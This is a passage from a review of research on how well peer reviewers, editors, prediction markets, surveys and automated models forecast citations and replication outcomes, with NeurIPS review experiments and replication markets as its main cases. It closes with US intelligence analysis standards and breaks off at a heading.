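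So journals with no skill at identifying the very top papers might have missed all 14, and the misses would be only mildly surprising from journals with a little skill. They are somewhat more surprising because the three journals' prestige should have pushed the papers they published up the ranking. Even so, the misses are poor evidence that editors are biased against exceptional papers. The 12 desk rejections aren't much evidence of bias either, since 772 of the 1,008 manuscripts (77%) were desk-rejected by at least one of the journals. At that rate, 14 manuscripts chosen at random would include about 11 that had been desk-rejected.

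The mistaken rejections may also have harmed science less than they harmed the journals. According to Clancy, every highly cited paper in the sample was published within 500 days of its submission.

### Referees and editors in economics

In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, mostly from 2004 to 2013. Economists often post drafts before publication, so even papers that are never published in a journal can be cited. Card and DellaVigna found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and that editors followed them closely. Papers with better recommendations were also more likely to be among the most-cited 2%.

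To interpret these patterns, Card and DellaVigna start from a simple model in which editors want to accept the papers with the highest expected quality, and citations measure quality with some random error but no bias. Under this model, anything that predicts citations should influence the editor in proportion to how well it predicts them. If a glowing report and a famous author each predicted 20% more citations, for example, each should raise the chance of acceptance by the same amount. Card and DellaVigna then relax the model to allow that editors may set a higher bar for some papers, that citations may overstate the quality of some papers, and that publication may itself bring citations.

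The last of these makes it hard to tell whether referees recognise good papers or merely help to make them famous. Suppose that papers with enthusiastic reports average 100 citations and papers with hostile reports average 40. Some of that gap exists because the enthusiastic reports got papers into a leading journal. Card and DellaVigna also followed the rejected papers, which got no such help, and those with better recommendations still received more citations. Referees therefore recognised something about the papers that their own influence on publication can't explain. (Differences in leniency between editors offer another way to separate the two. If similar papers go to a strict editor and a lenient one, any additional citations to the lenient editor's papers are probably an effect of publication.)

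Two results didn't fit the simple model. First, papers by highly published authors received more citations than other papers with the same referee recommendations and the same publication outcome. Either referees held these authors to a higher standard, or readers cite well-known authors more than their papers deserve. Second, editors gave more weight to the views of highly published referees, even though these referees predicted citations no better than others did.

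In later work on how long editors take to decide, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues found that editors spend more time on close calls, but gain only modest additional information, which hardly improves their decisions.

### Editors who forecast citations directly

Referees are seldom asked to predict how many citations a paper will get. In *Evaluation of Editors’ Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, Schroter, Weber and colleagues asked ten editors at *The BMJ* to do so for manuscripts that had been sent for peer review and reached an editorial meeting in 2015 or 2016. Before each meeting, the editors independently predicted how many citations each manuscript would receive in its year of publication and the next. They chose between none, fewer than 10, 10 to 17 (around the journal's average at the time), and more than 17.

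Of the 530 manuscripts, 507 had been published by the end of 2019, in *The BMJ* or elsewhere. Of these, 57% got fewer than 10 citations, 20% got 10 to 17, and 23% got more. Manuscripts for which an editor forecast more citations tended to get more, but the editors chose the right category for only 31% to 54% of manuscripts. Predicting fewer than 10 citations for every manuscript would probably have been more accurate than nearly all of the editors' forecasts.

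The editors had a little information about which papers would do better, but too little to justify predicting anything other than the most common outcome as often as they did. Schroter and colleagues also calculated kappa, which measures how much two sets of categories agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The editors' values ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, while always giving the same answer has a kappa of 0.

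The manuscripts had passed the editors' first screening, so range restriction probably made the forecasts look less accurate. Accepted manuscripts had a median of 12 citations and rejected ones a median of 5, but some of that difference may be due to *The BMJ*'s readership.

### Rejected papers across ecology

Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a much wider range of journals. They asked researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals where else they had submitted each paper. About 24% replied, providing 10,580 usable submission histories. Nearly two-thirds of the papers had appeared in the first journal the researchers tried.

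Their most useful comparison is between papers published in the same journal and year, some of which another journal had previously rejected, so the journal's prestige is the same for both groups. When a rejected paper moved to a journal with a similar impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers), it got 16% fewer citations than the typical paper there that hadn't been rejected before. When it moved to a journal with a clearly higher impact factor, it got 22% fewer. Papers that moved to a journal with a moderately lower impact factor were cited about as often as the others there. This suggests that the first journal was right, on average, to consider these papers weaker than what it usually published.

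Paine and Fox also report that rejected papers got 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. This is hard to reconcile with the gaps of 16% and 22%. The 40% comes from a ratio that divides by each rejected paper's own citations, so papers with almost no citations can change it a lot. The smaller gaps are probably a better guide.

They then looked at high-impact papers, which they defined as the most-cited tenth for their journal. These were 23% as likely as other papers to have been desk-rejected, and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review. Editors working alone seemed better than editors with referees at not rejecting papers that would later succeed, which is nearly the opposite of what the 12 desk rejections in medicine suggested. But accepted papers benefit from the journal's name, which rejected papers usually lack, so these figures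 somewhat overstate how well the journals judged papers.

Paine and Fox consider mistaken rejections rare because only 9.2% of rejected papers were later among the most-cited tenth of papers in the journals that published them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 10% of all papers in a journal are in that group by definition, so the rejected papers were almost as likely to get there as any others. Most of them had moved to a journal with a lower impact factor, where the competition was easier, but the figure still can't show that journals seldom reject papers that will do well. A better figure is 3.8%, the share of papers that moved to a lower-ranked journal and still got more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them, although these papers had to overcome the lower prestige of their new journal.

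The survey leaves out papers never published in an indexed journal, which were probably weak on the whole. Including them would make the journals look better. Authors also seem to have under-reported rejections, since the rejection rates they gave for five journals were only 58% to 71% of the true rates. Paine and Fox both edited journals in the study.

### Two committees for the same papers

None of these studies shows how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes full, peer-reviewed papers, tested this in 2014. They randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. The reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates.

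In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs. Of the 166 papers that received a decision from both committees, both accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The committees disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed about 37.5% on average.

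The most discussed result was that each committee would have accepted only about half of the other's choices, so half of the accepted papers might have been different under another committee. This figure is uncertain because the sample contains few acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the range at roughly 38% to 64%. Rejections were more consistent, partly because most papers get rejected anyway, and a paper that one committee rejected had about an 82% chance of rejection by the other.

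The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, which is low enough to explain the disagreement about acceptances. At that correlation, two committees that each accept the top quarter of papers will agree on about half of their choices.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to individual reviewers. Their model splits each score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The shared part and the reviewer's own opinion had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.50 once leniency is removed. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees.

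The single-reviewer reliability of 0.50 doesn't quite match the correlation of 0.55 between the committees' scores. Those scores were averages of about three reviews, and with a reliability of 0.50 the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.75 between such averages. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of only about 0.29, which is close to the figures for grant reviewers. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved their scores closer together, which would make them seem more reliable within a committee than they were.

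Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, when the conference was much larger. The committees disagreed about 23% of papers, and again about half of the accepted list would have changed with a different committee. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates reviewer noise from the ordinary reviews of another machine-learning conference, ICLR, without duplicate committees. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation produces almost exactly the same rate of disagreement as the 2021 experiment.

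Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal, since committees can agree and still choose badly. They add that if reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because an unusual kind of paper will then sometimes be accepted, whereas reviewers who shared a prejudice against it would reject it every time.

### Scores and citations at NeurIPS

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones, then took the logarithm of each citation count. Reviewers had given each paper a quality score from 1 to 10, said whether it could have a major impact, and rated their confidence in their review.

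| Rating | Papers | Correlation with citations | Correlation between the two committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Potential impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The last column comes from the papers that both committees reviewed, whether or not the conference accepted them.

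Quality scores had almost no relationship to later citations among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most-cited rejected paper that Cortes and Lawrence found had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Range restriction accounts for part of the difference between 0.05 and 0.22. The accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score. If the same straight-line relation held for every submission, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected three-quarters would imply about 0.30 overall and about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is lower than that by about two standard errors, so there is some evidence that the scores work worse at the top, but not a lot. (NIH scores had the opposite pattern, with the steepest relation among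 the best proposals.)

The correlation among the rejected papers may also be too high. Some of those papers were later published in good conferences and journals, while others stayed on the authors' websites or on preprint servers. If later reviewers liked the same papers, those papers would have reached larger audiences, and the scores would seem to predict citations partly because reviewers have similar tastes. The accepted papers all appeared at the same conference, so their correlation doesn't have this problem.

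The committees agreed fairly well about quality and much less about potential impact, but their impact ratings predicted later citations better. Reliability and predictive validity can therefore be quite different. A rough correction for the disagreement raises the correlation between impact ratings and citations from 0.16 to about 0.3, while the same correction leaves the correlation for quality ratings at about 0.07.

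Confidence was the best predictor of the three, although it was supposed to describe the reviewer and not the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts readers. Reviewers may also feel more confident about popular topics, which have more researchers to cite a paper.

### Whether citations are a fair test

Many editors would object that these studies are unfair to reviewers, who weren't trying to predict citations. Bloom (2014), then executive editor of *The BMJ*, made this argument in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, a reply to Siler and colleagues. She says the journal's research editors look for papers that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership, and don't choose papers for their likely citations. A journal that doctors read might therefore be right to reject an excellent laboratory study. She also distinguishes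 the work of referees from that of editors, which people tend to lump together. Referees check whether the authors did the work properly and whether the conclusions follow, while editors decide which papers are interesting or important enough for the journal. Citations are weak evidence of how well referees do their checks.

The reviews give this objection some support. Clancy describes how Teplitskiy and Bakanic studied 167 articles published in the *American Sociological Review* in the 1970s and found no significant relation between reviewers' scores and citations. Reviewers mostly wrote about the soundness of the argument, specific faults and their general impressions. Only about 20% of their positive comments and 6% of their negative ones concerned the choice of topic, which probably has a large effect on citations. The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence, though, because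 a sample of 167 would detect a true correlation of 0.1 only about one time in four.

But reviewers don't do much better when asked directly about impact. At NeurIPS, asking about potential impact raised the correlation with citations from 0.05 to 0.16, and editors at *The BMJ* predicted poorly even when asked to forecast citation counts. Some of the poor results arise because reviewers are judging something other than impact, but most of the difficulty seems to remain when impact is what they are asked to judge.

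Prestige is a more serious problem for studies that compare accepted papers with rejected ones. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* addresses it using submissions to the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* (JASSS). Rejected papers that later came out in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, against 34.4 for JASSS's own papers. More than half of the rejected manuscripts had gone to journals with higher impact factors, yet only 38% of those got more citations than JASSS's papers averaged that year. This doesn't rule out prestige as the cause of the gap, because citations are so uneven that most papers in any journal fall below its average, and 38% is not obviously a bad result.

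Comparisons within one journal, or among papers that one journal rejected, better separate the accuracy of reviews from the effect of a journal's prestige. Card and DellaVigna found that reviewers' recommendations were related to citations among rejected papers. Paine and Fox found that rejected papers later published in a journal ranked no lower were cited less than other papers in that journal. An advantage from appearing in the more prestigious journal can't explain either result.

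If reviewers and readers both favour well-known authors, that alone could make reviewers' scores predict citations. Zhang, Clauset and colleagues analysed more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2015 to 2020, according to the University of Vermont's *new study reveals editorial trends top science journals*. The acceptance rate was 11.6% for papers whose corresponding authors came from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% for those from the least prestigious. Editors and reviewers could see the authors' names. Zhang thinks the gap probably reflects both better research and the reviewers' response to status, but the data can't separate the two. Hiding authors' names from reviewers would help to test whether status explains the link between scores and citations, though readers would still see the names afterwards.

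Clancy accepts that random error in citation counts lowers these correlations, but doubts that it explains why reviewers predict citations so poorly, because other things predict citations better than review scores do. At NeurIPS, even reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their scores did, although random error would have weakened that correlation too.

Citations can still be a reasonable measure of how much other researchers used a paper, and Paine and Fox note that they rise with other measures of influence, such as downloads. Citations are a much poorer measure of whether the paper was right. If they are used to judge referees, a referee who doubted a highly cited paper counts as mistaken even if the paper later failed to replicate. Testing that referee's judgment requires a different outcome, such as whether another team gets the same result.

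## Forecasts of which published findings will replicate

A replication tests a published hypothesis again with newly collected data. In a *direct* replication, the new team follows the original design and analysis as closely as it can. Since 2012, several research groups have asked forecasters to predict the results of direct replications, mostly in psychology and economics, before the results were public.

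These forecasts avoid some of the problems that complicate studies of grants and papers. The organisers ask forecasters about the same outcome they later measure, whereas referees weren't trying to predict citations. The replications go ahead whatever the forecasters think, so a pessimistic forecast can't cause a failure by depriving a project of money or readers. Outcomes are available for findings with low forecasts as well as high ones, which removes the most direct form of range restriction.

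### What counts as a successful replication

Most replication projects choose one main finding from each paper. They count the replication as a success if the new effect is in the same direction as the original and has a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect.

This pass mark makes the outcome measure noisy, because a replication can miss a real effect. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Two of the early projects chose samples large enough to give about 90% power to detect the originally reported effect. But published effects tend to be exaggerated, because journals prefer significant results and small studies often get them only when chance inflates the measured effect. If the real effect is half the reported size, a replication designed for 90% power has only about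 37%, and will usually miss it. Later projects used larger samples for this reason.

### From a published claim to a payout

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes prediction markets on 44 studies from three leading psychology journals. A large collaboration, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, was about to repeat the studies. About 45 researchers, from graduate students to professors, traded in each of two rounds, in 2012 and 2014.

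For each claim, forecasters could read the original paper and the replication team's plans. They first answered a survey on how likely the hypothesis was to replicate, from 0% to 100%, and how well they knew the topic. The market then opened for two weeks. Each trader received $100 to spend across all the claims in the round. A contract on a claim paid $1 if the study replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a trader who believed the chance was 70% should have been willing to pay up to 70 cents. The market price can therefore be read, with some caveats, as the group's estimate of the probability that the study would replicate.

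Traders dealt with an automated market maker, a program that always offers a price and adjusts it after each trade. The price in dollars was

e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

where s is the net number of contracts the program has sold and b, which Dreber and colleagues set to 100, controls how far each trade moves the price. With no net sales, the price is 50 cents. Suppose that a trader then bets $10 on success. They get about 19 contracts, at an average of 52 cents each, and the price rises to 55 cents. They will gain about $9 if the study replicates and lose their $10 if it doesn't. A second trader who thinks that the chance is only 40% can now pay 45 cents for a contract that pays $1 on failure, which they believe is worth 60 cents. Their bet pushes the price back down.

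The organisers paid the traders about five months after each market closed, using the final market price for any replication still unfinished. Nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to run. A few replicators already had their results when trading ended, but they had agreed to keep them secret.

By the time of publication, 41 of the replications were complete and 16 (39%) had succeeded. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market correctly predicted 29 of the 41 results (71%). The average survey answer was correct for 23 of 40 (58%), and giving more weight to people who said they knew the topic lowered this to 20. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for 25 of the 41, four fewer than the market.

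### The pooled results for 103 findings

A sample of 41 is too small to show much about how well forecasters do. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the data from this project and three similar ones. The table also shows the accuracy someone could have achieved by giving the same answer for every finding in a project.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market forecast | Market correct | Survey correct | Best constant answer |
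|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 37.5% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

Across all 103 findings, market prices correlated with replication at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.70) and average survey answers at 0.56 (0.42 to 0.68). These correlations are far higher than those between review scores and citations. In an earlier poster on the same data, Gordon (2019) reports Brier scores of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

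The forecasters were too optimistic. The average market price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The excess of about 14 points in the market prices was a costly error. Lowering every price by 14 points would have improved the markets' Brier score from 0.192 to about 0.17. (Nobody knew the size of the correction beforehand, although later forecasters could use it.)

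Low statistical power in the replications may explain some of the apparent optimism, since traders who correctly believed an effect was real lost money if the replication failed to detect it. Forecasts for the *Nature* and *Science* studies, whose replications had much more power, were almost exactly right on average. But market forecasts for Many Labs 2 were 19 points too high, even though it also had very large samples. That project required a p-value below 0.0001 for a replication to count as successful, and forecasters may not have fully accounted for this.

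The markets' predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings they predicted would fail to replicate, 28 did fail, but only 47 (65%) of the 72 they predicted would replicate did so. Prices were generally too high, so a finding had to look quite doubtful for its price to fall below 50%. A price below 50% was therefore strong evidence against a finding, while a price somewhat above 50% was only weak evidence for it.

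### Whether trading improves on a survey

Prediction markets take more effort to run than surveys, and the evidence that they forecast replications better is weak. The markets were right about 73% of findings and the surveys about 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, Gordon and colleagues found a clear difference in average absolute error (the distance between the forecast and the outcome), which was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the surveys.

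But forecasters can lower their expected absolute error by exaggerating. Someone who believes that a finding has a 70% chance of replicating has an expected error of 0.42 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%. Market prices were more extreme than average survey answers, so they would probably have done better on this measure even if they contained no more information. Exaggerating doesn't improve a forecaster's expected Brier score, and on that measure the markets' advantage was small.

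The two methods also ranked the findings very similarly, with a correlation of 0.85 between prices and survey averages. Prices seem to have reflected most of what the traders knew early on, since about 65% of the eventual reduction in error came within the first hour of trading and trades after the first week hardly helped.

However, the prospect of trading may have improved the survey forecasts. All the survey answers in the pooled data were given before the market opened by people who went on to trade. People who expect to bet money on their opinions may read the papers more carefully than people who only fill in a form.

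### SCORE and its 3,000 papers

The largest attempt to forecast replications was part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It sampled claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Two teams then collected forecasts for 3,000 of the papers, far too many to replicate.

One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. According to its call for forecasters, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), the team expected 500 participants, who would trade with play money. It planned to award over $100,000 in prizes to the most accurate. The other team, repliCATS, used structured discussion in small groups. Group members read a paper and privately estimated its chance of replicating, then saw one another's estimates and reasons. They discussed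 the claim and made a second private estimate, and the team combined the second estimates mathematically.

Gordon (2021) reported in a doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims*, that COVID-19 restrictions had delayed the replications needed to check the market forecasts. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) eventually compared both sets of forecasts with 37 high-powered replications.

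| Method | Median AUC (range) | Median share correct (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

The ranges seem to cover different ways of combining the individual forecasts. The Center for Open Science's press release, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), reports success rates of 76% and 78%, the best result in each range. The medians are the better guide, because a method chosen for scoring best on 37 known outcomes will probably score lower on new claims.

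An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 if half the findings replicate and the forecasts for successful and failed replications each follow a normal distribution. The pooled correlation of 0.58 is higher, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.84 under the same assumptions. But SCORE's AUC comes from only 37 outcomes, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.60 to 0.92, so the forecasts could have been as accurate as those in the earlier projects or considerably less accurate.

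The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether betting or discussion works better. The two methods have identical median AUCs, and the gap between 73% and 68% correct is about two of the 37 papers. A reliable comparison would need far more replications.

### Classic findings

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts about famous experiments, which forecasters may have taught or tried to build on and so might predict especially well. The 28 original papers, on social psychology and decision making, had a median of 1,039 citations. Students and early-career researchers at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications, and forecasters made predictions in two rounds, in 2019 and 2020.

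Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated, while the markets predicted 70% on average and the survey 65%. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for the survey (−0.12 to 0.58). Each method was right about 18 findings, two more than someone who predicted that everything would replicate. The Brier score was 0.22 for the markets and 0.24 for the survey.

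The intervals are wide, so the results are compatible with both the pooled correlations and much weaker ones. The markets' correlation was 0.08 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, but with only 12 and 16 findings, chance could easily produce a difference that large. Eight of the studies were also harder to forecast than usual, because their success depended on how many of several results held up. On the other hand, Chandrashekar and colleagues didn't register their analysis plan in advance, which leaves more room for choices that happen to favour a positive result.

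### Beginners and experienced researchers

If forecasters succeed because they know how to judge research, people with more training should forecast better. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared 88 undergraduates with 98 more experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers. Both groups used the repliCATS procedure to assess 100 claims from papers that had not been peer reviewed. The experienced participants had published eight papers on average and scored 11.9 out of 22 on a statistics and research methods quiz, compared with 6.6 for the undergraduates.

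The extra training made no visible difference. Replicators completed 29 tests with enough statistical power, and 19 of the claims replicated. After discussion, individual beginners were right about 69% of the claims they assessed and experienced participants about 61%. Pooling the estimates within each discussion group gave 66% for beginners and 64% for experienced participants. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and neither was statistically significant.

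Predicting success for every claim would have been right 66% of the time, so neither group showed much forecasting skill. The study therefore can't show whether training adds to that skill. Its claims were probably unusually hard to predict, because they concerned behaviour in a pandemic that was changing month by month. Replicators tested 13 of them with existing data from other sources, often from another time or place, so a claim could fail because conditions had changed. After discussion, experienced participants were right about 72% of the 16 claims tested with new data and 54% of the other 13. None of the participants had much specialist knowledge of most of the topics, so the comparison between the groups is about skill in judging research methods.

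The same paper describes two other cases in which experts did badly. In one, surveys and markets were right about only half of 22 tests of whether established theories held in a new setting. In the other, cancer researchers forecast whether replications of five mouse experiments would produce the original results. None did, and the researchers were right 30% of the time. These samples were small, but they give some reason to doubt that the pooled accuracy of 73% would hold in other fields or in tests that change the original design.

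### What forecasters add to the p-value

The original paper's p-value contains a lot of information about whether its finding will replicate. Suppose an original study got p = 0.04, and that the real effect is exactly as large as the one it observed. An identical study would then get a significant result only about 54% of the time. For an original p-value of 0.005, the figure is 80%. The real chances are usually lower because published effects are exaggerated, and weak results suffer most from this, since more of them reached significance by luck. (Larger replication samples push the chances back up.)

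Gordon and colleagues split the 103 pooled findings by whether the original p-value was above 0.005. About 74% of the findings at or below that value replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. This simple split had a correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes, not far below the 0.58 for market prices.

*Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a blog post that argues for statistical rules over prediction markets, used the split as a forecasting rule, predicting that a finding would replicate only if its original p-value was below 0.005. The rule was right about 74 findings, and the markets were right about 75. It is hard to justify weeks of trading by dozens of researchers for one more correct prediction.

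The market's predictions contained some information that the p-value rule lacked, though, which a count of correct answers doesn't show. In the blog post's regression, which included both the predictions and the rule, each helped to predict replication independently of the other. Part of the traders' added information may come from seeing the exact p-value, since the rule treats 0.006 and 0.049 alike.

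A forecaster who gave a 74% chance of replication to findings with small p-values and 28% to the rest would have had a Brier score of about 0.20, almost the same as the markets' 0.192. But this forecaster would have needed to know the two groups' replication rates in advance. If the markets could have used hindsight in the same way to correct their average optimism, they would have scored about 0.17. So the traders were better than the p-value rule at distinguishing findings that would replicate from those that wouldn't, but their optimism cancelled most of that advantage.

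Results for the COVID-19 claims were less favourable. A separate team ran a prediction market on them and set each claim's starting price from its original p-value. The starting prices correctly predicted the outcomes of 76% of the 29 claims and had a correlation of 0.47 with the outcomes. The final prices were correct for 69% of the claims, with a correlation of 0.41. The difference in accuracy is only two claims, so trading probably did no real harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

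The plausibility of a claim also helps forecasters a little. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each finding were right 59% of the time, presumably because some claims sounded less believable. Those who were also told the strength of the original evidence were right 67% of the time, so people without specialist training can use information about the evidence when someone explains it to them.

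A finding's field of research also helps predict whether it will replicate. According to the blog post, a third of the 54 social psychology findings in the pooled data replicated, compared with 65% of the other 49. Someone who predicted failure for all of social psychology and success for everything else would have been right about 68 of the 103 findings, as many as the surveys got right. This rule was chosen in hindsight, but social psychology's problems were already well known when forecasters made most of these predictions. Some of their success may therefore have come from knowing which fields had problems rather than from judging individual studies.

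The markets did distinguish between findings within social psychology. Their predictions were correct for 41 of the 54, while always predicting failure would have been correct for 36. The p-value rule was correct for 44. Outside social psychology, the markets were correct for 34 of 49 findings and the rule for 30, while always predicting success would have been correct for 32. The samples are too small for any of these differences to establish that one method is better.

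Traders also paid some attention to sample size. Dreber and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between a replication's statistical power and its market price. But traders sometimes missed available evidence. One Many Labs 2 claim concerned whether asking people about their marriage first changes how they rate their life as a whole. A 2005 analysis had already combined the existing studies and found the original result unusually large. Traders still put the claim's chance of replicating at 72%, and it failed to replicate.

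### Automated forecasts

If p-values and other simple facts are so informative, software should be able to do much of the forecasters' work. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained a statistical model on data from four replication projects. The model correctly predicted the outcome for 70% of findings it hadn't been trained on (AUC 0.77) and for 71% in a later test on new replications (AUC 0.73). Its most useful inputs included the original study's sample size and effect size.

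Another early system, from Pennsylvania State University, replaced human traders with bots that bet on each paper based on its measurable features. The university's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences reported an accuracy of about 90%, but the system scored only 68 of the 192 papers in the test. Leaving out the other 124 probably made its task much easier.

SCORE was a harder test for automated methods. Three teams, including the one from Pennsylvania State, built systems to assess the programme's claims. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three systems could distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

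One possible reason is that the teams designed these systems to predict the human experts' assessments rather than the replication results. This was a natural choice because there were human forecasts for thousands of papers and replication results for comparatively few. But a system that copies the forecasts imperfectly adds its own errors to theirs. Suppose a system's scores correlate at 0.5 with the human forecasts, and those forecasts correlate at 0.45 with replication. If the scores contain no other information about replication, they will correlate with it at only about 0.22, which would usually be too weak to detect with a few dozen outcomes.

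The Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, then invited outside teams to compete in its Predicting Replicability Challenge, which ran for three rounds in 2025 and 2026. Teams could use any automated method, including large language models, and received results from earlier replications as training data. They gave each new claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers compared their Brier scores with 0.25, the score for giving every claim a 50% probability.

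| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top- and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

These figures use each team's best-performing model in each round, which makes the teams look somewhat better than if they had to choose a model in advance. Even with this advantage, they failed in the first round. In the second round, the models clearly had some predictive ability, since 78% of the top-rated fifth of claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated fifth.

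The teams' models may have learned something specific to SCORE. The claims in the first two rounds came from that programme, and teams in the second round could train on the results of the first. The third round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and nearly half the teams did worse than 0.25. Their models still ranked the claims fairly well: 61% of claims in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But their probabilities were less accurate, especially for the claims they most confidently predicted would replicate.

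The Center for Open Science suggests that teams expected too many successes because more claims had replicated in the earlier rounds. This can explain only part of the decline. Overestimating the average replication rate by nine percentage points adds less than 0.01 to a Brier score. That could have pushed a borderline team above 0.25, but it can't explain why several teams scored much worse. Overconfidence about individual claims is a more likely cause, although 41 claims are too few to be sure.

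Beating 0.25 is also a low standard. Before the third round, the Center for Open Science said that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 before automated forecasts could be a practical way to evaluate research. The human markets in the pooled data scored 0.192, on a different set of findings and without correction for the traders' optimism.

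## Ratings of intelligence reports and the accuracy of their forecasts

An intelligence report usually contains a forecast and an argument for it. Official reviewers in the United States grade the argument by checking whether the analyst described the sources properly, explained the uncertainty and considered alternatives. Unlike the replication forecasters, who predicted an outcome directly, they don't normally check whether the forecast came true. If the reviewers' ratings also predict accuracy, agencies can use them to decide which reports to trust before the outcomes are known.

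### Why US agencies adopted written standards

US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October 2002 they misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint view. Several inquiries blamed poor analysis, and in 2004 Congress passed a law that required common standards for analysts and an office to check reports against them. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015.

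The directive contains nine *tradecraft standards*. An analyst should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in the main judgments
3. separate information from assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
5. show why the subject matters to the reader and what it implies
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain how the judgments differ from earlier ones, or why they haven't changed
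8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual information where appropriate

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, review the objections to these reforms. Some critics think political leaders were more at fault than analysts. Before the Iraq war, for example, an official who had met Curve Ball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, questioned his credibility. A senior CIA officer replied that the war was "going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". Better reasoning by analysts would hardly have helped in that case. Other critics say the standards are common sense and analysts already followed them. Marcoci and colleagues take no side on who was to blame, and ask whether the standards can at least reduce analysts' own errors.

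### How a reviewer grades a report

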